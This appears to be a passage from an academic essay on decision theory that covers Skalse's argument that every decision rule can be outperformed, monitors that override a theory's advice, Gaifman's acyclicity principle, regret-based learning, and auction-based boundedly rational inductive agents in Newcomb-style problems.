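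The last possibility is to rely on judgement that follows no stated rule. Everyone does this somewhere, as the walker at the fork does in going left, because a person who needed a rule for applying each rule would never apply any. MacAskill's proposal also relies on such judgement, since no formula determines how much credence EDT deserves. The exact credence hardly matters in Newcomb's problem, because every credence above 0.1% gives the same answer. It matters more in the two-box sale, where someone for whom the better box has exactly even odds buys if their credence in EDT is 60% and declines if it is 70%. Few people could say which of those credences they have.

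She can at least settle on a figure before the seller arrives. If she writes down 60%, buys a box, finds it empty and then raises the figure to 70% because she disliked the result, she has overridden the higher-level theory while appearing only to correct an input.

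## Whether any rule or monitor can avoid every bad case

Decision theories, internal checks and ways of weighing several theories all give a bad result in some case. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no rule can avoid this, because anyone who knows what a rule recommends can build a problem in which a different rule does better.

### Two boxes set against a theory

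Let X be any decision theory. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds nothing if X permits taking it, and $2,000 if X doesn't. The agent knows all this, and she may take either box but not both. Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one act, so X permits taking only the clear box, only the closed box, or either one.

| X permits | Closed box holds | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
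|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, by taking the closed box |
| Only the closed box | $0 | $0 | $1,000, by taking the clear box |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000, by taking the clear box |

If X permits only one of the boxes, a rival who takes the other ends up $1,000 ahead. If X permits both, a follower of X may take the clear box and do as well as anyone, but she may also choose by tossing a coin, which yields $500 on average. A rule that requires taking the clear box never does worse than X here and can do better.

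The argument works for any theory because the person who fills the closed box needs to know only what X recommends. If X's advice depends on the agent's beliefs, that person works out what X recommends to someone with those beliefs. A theory falls outside the table only if it sometimes permits no option, as a strict requirement of ratifiability does in the case of Paul and his button. The closed box would then hold $2,000, but the theory wouldn't permit anyone to take it.

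Skalse's argument shows that every theory can be outperformed, but this is a weaker conclusion than that of the exploitation arguments because it doesn't show that every theory can be exploited. X's followers do best if it permits only the clear box, and they then leave with $1,000 more than they brought. Nobody takes money from them, and the $1,000 comes from the person who filled the boxes.

### Adding a monitor

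Suppose X permits taking only the clear box, and its follower has a monitor that can work this out. The closed box must then hold $2,000, because X doesn't permit taking it. The monitor therefore blocks X's recommendation, and she takes the closed box, which gets her $1,000 more than following X would have.

Skalse considers a patched theory, X+, under which people follow X except in the problem built against X, where they should take the closed box. But X+ is also a theory, so someone can build a new problem against it by filling a new pair of boxes according to what X+ recommends.

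A monitor that follows a fixed rule has the same weakness. Together, the theory and the monitor take in a situation and return an act, so they form one rule. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, describes programs with this structure, in which one machine computes under the control of another and the result is a single external action. The person who fills the boxes can run both parts to see which act they return. He leaves the closed box empty if they permit taking it, and otherwise puts in $2,000, which the agent leaves behind. Adding a second monitor to watch the first wouldn't help the agent, because he could run all three parts.

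Monitors can still be useful. A monitor that stops a causal decision theorist from paying $1 for a box that is probably empty protects him from every seller who relies on his following CDT. Problems designed to exploit the theory and monitor together may be much rarer than problems designed to exploit the theory alone, or may do less harm. Skalse's argument implies that some bad case always remains, but not that the agent is likely to face it.

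### Whether judgement escapes

Someone might hope to avoid the bad case by using her own informal judgement as the monitor. Whoever sets up the boxes must be able to compute what X recommends, and Skalse says that this must presumably be possible if anyone can follow X. But nobody can write out a person's judgement and run it in the same way, and if nobody can foresee her decision, nobody can fill the boxes to make it turn out badly.

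But an opponent who can predict her choice doesn't need to know how she makes it. Suppose he puts $2,000 in the closed box only when he expects her to leave it, and is right 75% of the time whichever box she takes. If she takes the closed box, she gets 0.25 × $2,000 = $500 on average. If she takes the clear box, she gets $1,000 and leaves behind a box that holds 0.75 × $2,000 = $1,500 on average. At any accuracy above 50%, the closed box holds less than $1,000 on average when she takes it and more than $1,000 when she leaves it.

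A predictor could reach such accuracy without understanding anyone's judgement. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that someone could stage Newcomb's problem with present technology by using statistical patterns in facts about people such as age and grades. The predictor needs to be right only just over 50.05% of the time for EDT to recommend one-boxing. In his version, participants can think for as long as they like after the prediction and change their minds. He doesn't expect anyone to run the experiment, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

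Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which may be beyond any possible technology. An accurate simulation would also reproduce her informal judgement, so using it would not protect her from being predicted.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, gives a reason to count even instinct as a rule. Some people can tell the sex of a chick at a glance. Gaifman says that we should describe someone who does this for a living as having made one decision, to trust her eye, which she carries out thousands of times, rather than as making a new decision about each chick. Someone who overrides her decision theory whenever its advice feels wrong has similarly adopted one policy. A predictor who knows what tends to feel wrong to her can treat that policy like any other rule.

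### Fair contests and equivalent problems

A defender of X might object that the contest is unfair to X, as it would be if someone fined X's followers. Skalse replies that the contents of the closed box depend on what X recommends, not on which theory the agent follows. The boxes can be filled before anyone knows who will choose, and two people who take the same box get the same amount. X's followers can't use the two-boxers' excuse that they never had a chance at the larger prize, because everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents.

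Skalse finds another reply more plausible, which is that X's follower and her rival aren't facing the same problem. He distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent:

- They are *physically* equivalent if the agents have the same acts available, with the same consequences and the same values.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
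- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition.

The follower of theory X and her rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but if each knows which theory she follows, their situations aren't epistemically equivalent. If X's follower took the closed box, this would be evidence that X permits taking it and that the box is empty, whereas her rival's choice is no evidence about what X permits. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the rival hasn't outperformed X's follower on the same problem.

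Anyone who accepts this reply must also apply it to Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist and a causalist who know their own theories can predict their own choices and draw different conclusions about what is in the opaque box. They would therefore face different problems, so one-boxers couldn't use their greater wealth to show that they had chosen better in the same problem. Skalse admits that people may find this result undesirable. If neither agent could predict her own choice, however, they might face the same problem.

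One could also say that X is right to recommend the clear box, even though the rival gets more, because X's followers would get nothing if it recommended the closed one. But the rival doesn't seem to be making a mistake when she takes $2,000, so the right act would depend on which theory a person follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the rival and X's follower face different problems.

A change to the set-up supports this view. If a perfect predictor fills the closed box according to what each person will do, rather than what X recommends, everyone who takes the closed box finds it empty and everyone who takes the clear box gets $1,000, so nobody can do better than the people who take the clear box. In Skalse's version, the rival gets $2,000 only because someone filled the boxes to disadvantage people who follow X, and she doesn't follow it.

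### A bonus for acting irrationally

Gaifman describes an offer that depends on the agent's reasons rather than, as with Skalse's boxes, on a recommended act. Two boxes hold $10 each, and Adam may take either the left one or both. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally, that is, if he makes a choice while believing that a different one would gain him more.

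1. Without the promise, Adam should take both boxes, since $20 is more than $10.
2. Taking only the left box therefore looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus and bring him $110.
3. But if he expects $110 from taking the left box, taking it is rational, and he gets no bonus.
4. He might try taking both boxes as the irrational choice. But if he expects the bonus for that, it is rational too.

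Adam could also toss a coin. If that were the rational thing to do, he would forfeit the bonus and get $15 on average, so he would do better to take both boxes.

Gaifman thinks Adam should disregard the promise and take the $20. He compares the promise to the sentence "What I am saying now is false", which seems to make a claim but doesn't. His *acyclicity principle* says that a person's reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to her choosing it. He makes an exception for choices meant to show somebody something, such as meeting a friend at the airport to express affection.

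Adam could still win the bonus by taking the left box on a whim while believing that he was throwing away $10. Going against his better judgement would then pay him $100, but he can't do it to get the money. He couldn't earn the bonus by following any theory or monitor, because following its advice to get the money would be rational.

Gaifman's solution is that a rational Adam can't use Mr Z's promise. This doesn't remove Skalse's problem, because when X permits only the clear box, the closed box contains $2,000 and a rival can take it.

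### Monitors that keep a record

A fixed monitor will make the same mistake every time someone sets the same trap. A monitor that learns from results could change its behaviour, but it first needs a way to determine which results to count.

Gaifman gives an example in which a choice changes the record used to make it. Eve follows any adviser who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions. Otherwise she goes by her feelings, which tell her to lend money to a friend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns her that the friend won't repay the loan, but also predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, the second prediction is wrong and Cassandra's record drops to seven out of nine, or 78%. By her own rule, Eve should then have followed her feelings and made the loan. If she makes the loan, Cassandra's record rises to eight out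 of nine, or 89%, and Eve should have followed her warning and refused. Gaifman answers that Eve can't use her present choice to judge the adviser who is helping her make it, so she should refuse the loan and add the failed prediction to the record afterwards.

Even if its record is up to date before each choice, a monitor needs a way to score the results. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem 100 times with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One-boxing averages 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 a round, and two-boxing averages 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The monitor could add up the money the agent receives, or it could hold the contents of the boxes fixed in each round and record how much more she would have got by choosing differently.

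| Choice in all 100 rounds | Average total received | Recorded loss with the boxes held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $90,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,100,000 | $0 |

The monitor will recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, if it scores her by the recorded losses, and taking one box, as EDT does, if it scores her by the money received. The designer therefore sided with one of the two theories by choosing how to score the results, before the monitor had recorded any.

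Researchers who study learning programs call the loss in the last column *regret*, and they often require a program's average regret to shrink towards zero. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) shows that meeting this requirement can force a program to earn as little as possible. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a program chooses option A with probability p. A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. A program that always chooses A earns 3/4 each time with a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses B earns only 1/4 but has no regret.

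Scoring by money received doesn't guarantee that a program will learn to one-box either. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn the value of each act from experience. If the rewards depend on such a program's whole policy, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which may not be the one that earns the most.

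Suppose the 90% accurate predictor foresees a program's habits but not its occasional experiments. While the program usually takes one box, the opaque box is full 90% of the time. One-boxing averages $900,000, and an experiment with two-boxing averages $901,000, so the program switches. Once it usually takes both boxes, the opaque box is full only 10% of the time. Two-boxing then averages $101,000, while an experiment with one-boxing averages $100,000, so the program never switches back.

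Experiments have produced better results in simple cases. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learning programs found the act with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues built a program that chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of possible models, without assigning a probability to each model. They report that it found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. "Optimal" here means earning the most reward, which two-boxers don't accept as the test of a strategy.

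Repeating Newcomb's problem can also change what CDT recommends. Neal thinks a proper version probably has to let each person play only once, so that no one has a reason to influence later predictions. If the predictor studies a player's past choices, taking both boxes today gains her $1,000 but may make the opaque box less likely to be full tomorrow. If it lowers that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points, CDT recommends taking one box today. A monitor that learned to one-box in such a series wouldn't have learned what to do when the problem occurs only once.

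### Letting hypotheses bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for agents that learn over a long series of decisions, and they call an agent that meets it a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and a predicted reward for every round. It must keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent itself expects, and it may keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the tests show that the actual rewards fall short of the predictions.

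They prove that one can build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its savings if those are smaller. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time.

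Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the clear box and the closed box, and a perfect predictor puts $2,000 in the closed box only when the agent will leave that box.

1. One hypothesis recommends the closed box and promises $2,000. It has saved $1,200, so it bids $1,200. Another recommends the clear box, promises $1,000, and has enough savings to bid that much.
2. The closed-box hypothesis wins. The agent takes the closed box and finds it empty. The hypothesis pays $1,200, receives nothing, and has no savings left.
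3. In the next round the clear-box hypothesis wins. It pays $1,000, receives $1,000, and can bid the same again.
4. The closed-box hypothesis can't win again until it has saved more than $1,000 from its allowance.

Under one of the allowance schemes that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, scaled to these amounts, the first hypothesis on the list gets $2,000 divided by the round number in each round. If the closed-box hypothesis is first and goes broke in round 1,000, it can win again in about round 1,650 and then in about round 2,720. The agent never stops testing it, but the share of rounds used for these tests falls towards zero.

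The promises are needed because a record of rewards alone can mislead. Suppose the agent picks a number from a set and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if there is none. If the agent tests the first on {0.3, 0.4} and the second on {0.6, 0.9}, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first can bid 0.9 for the second set and win. A record of people's overrides can mislead them in a similar way if they override only in unusual cases, because those cases may be harder or easier than the rest.

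### What the auction guarantees

In the long run, the agent's estimates aren't too high on average. If it can quickly identify an option in each round that pays at least a certain amount, its average reward will eventually be at least that amount. An agent offered the two $1 boxes could always walk away, so in the long run it wouldn't lose money on average. A similar guarantee covers options whose payoffs merely look random to a program with limited time, such as payoffs set by distant binary digits of π.

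The agent also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000 goes broke, provided that the predictor foresees the rounds in which that hypothesis wins the auction. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. Their standard uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives. They deliberately leave undefined what it would have received from other options, and causalists would object to this omission.

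The guarantees set no limit on how long the learning will take, and the agent may lose a great deal first. The agent also pursues only the reward in the present round, ignoring how its choice affects later ones. If two such agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate nearly always or settle on a pattern barely better for them than mutual defection. The theory guarantees each agent only as much as it could secure no matter what the other did.

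The agent also cannot include every program as fast as itself among its hypotheses. One such program would work out what the agent will choose, recommend something else and promise the highest possible reward. It would keep promising more than the agent expected, but the agent could never test it, because testing it would mean choosing what it recommends. The agent must therefore run slightly more slowly than its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an idealised learner that avoids a similar difficulty by consulting an oracle, but that learner needs unlimited computing power.

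An opponent with enough time to run the auction can still fill Skalse's boxes to the agent's disadvantage. The agent will learn to take the clear box in nearly every round and earn about $1,000 each time, as its guarantee requires. A rival who follows another rule can take $2,000 from the closed box in those rounds.

An agent that learns by trial must also survive its mistakes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies traps in the environment as the main difficulty for such learners. Bomb contains such a trap. A hypothesis that recommends the left-hand box can promise to save the agent $100, which is more than any hypothesis that recommends the right-hand box can truthfully promise. If the agent tests that hypothesis on seeing the bomb, it will die and have no later round in which to use the result.
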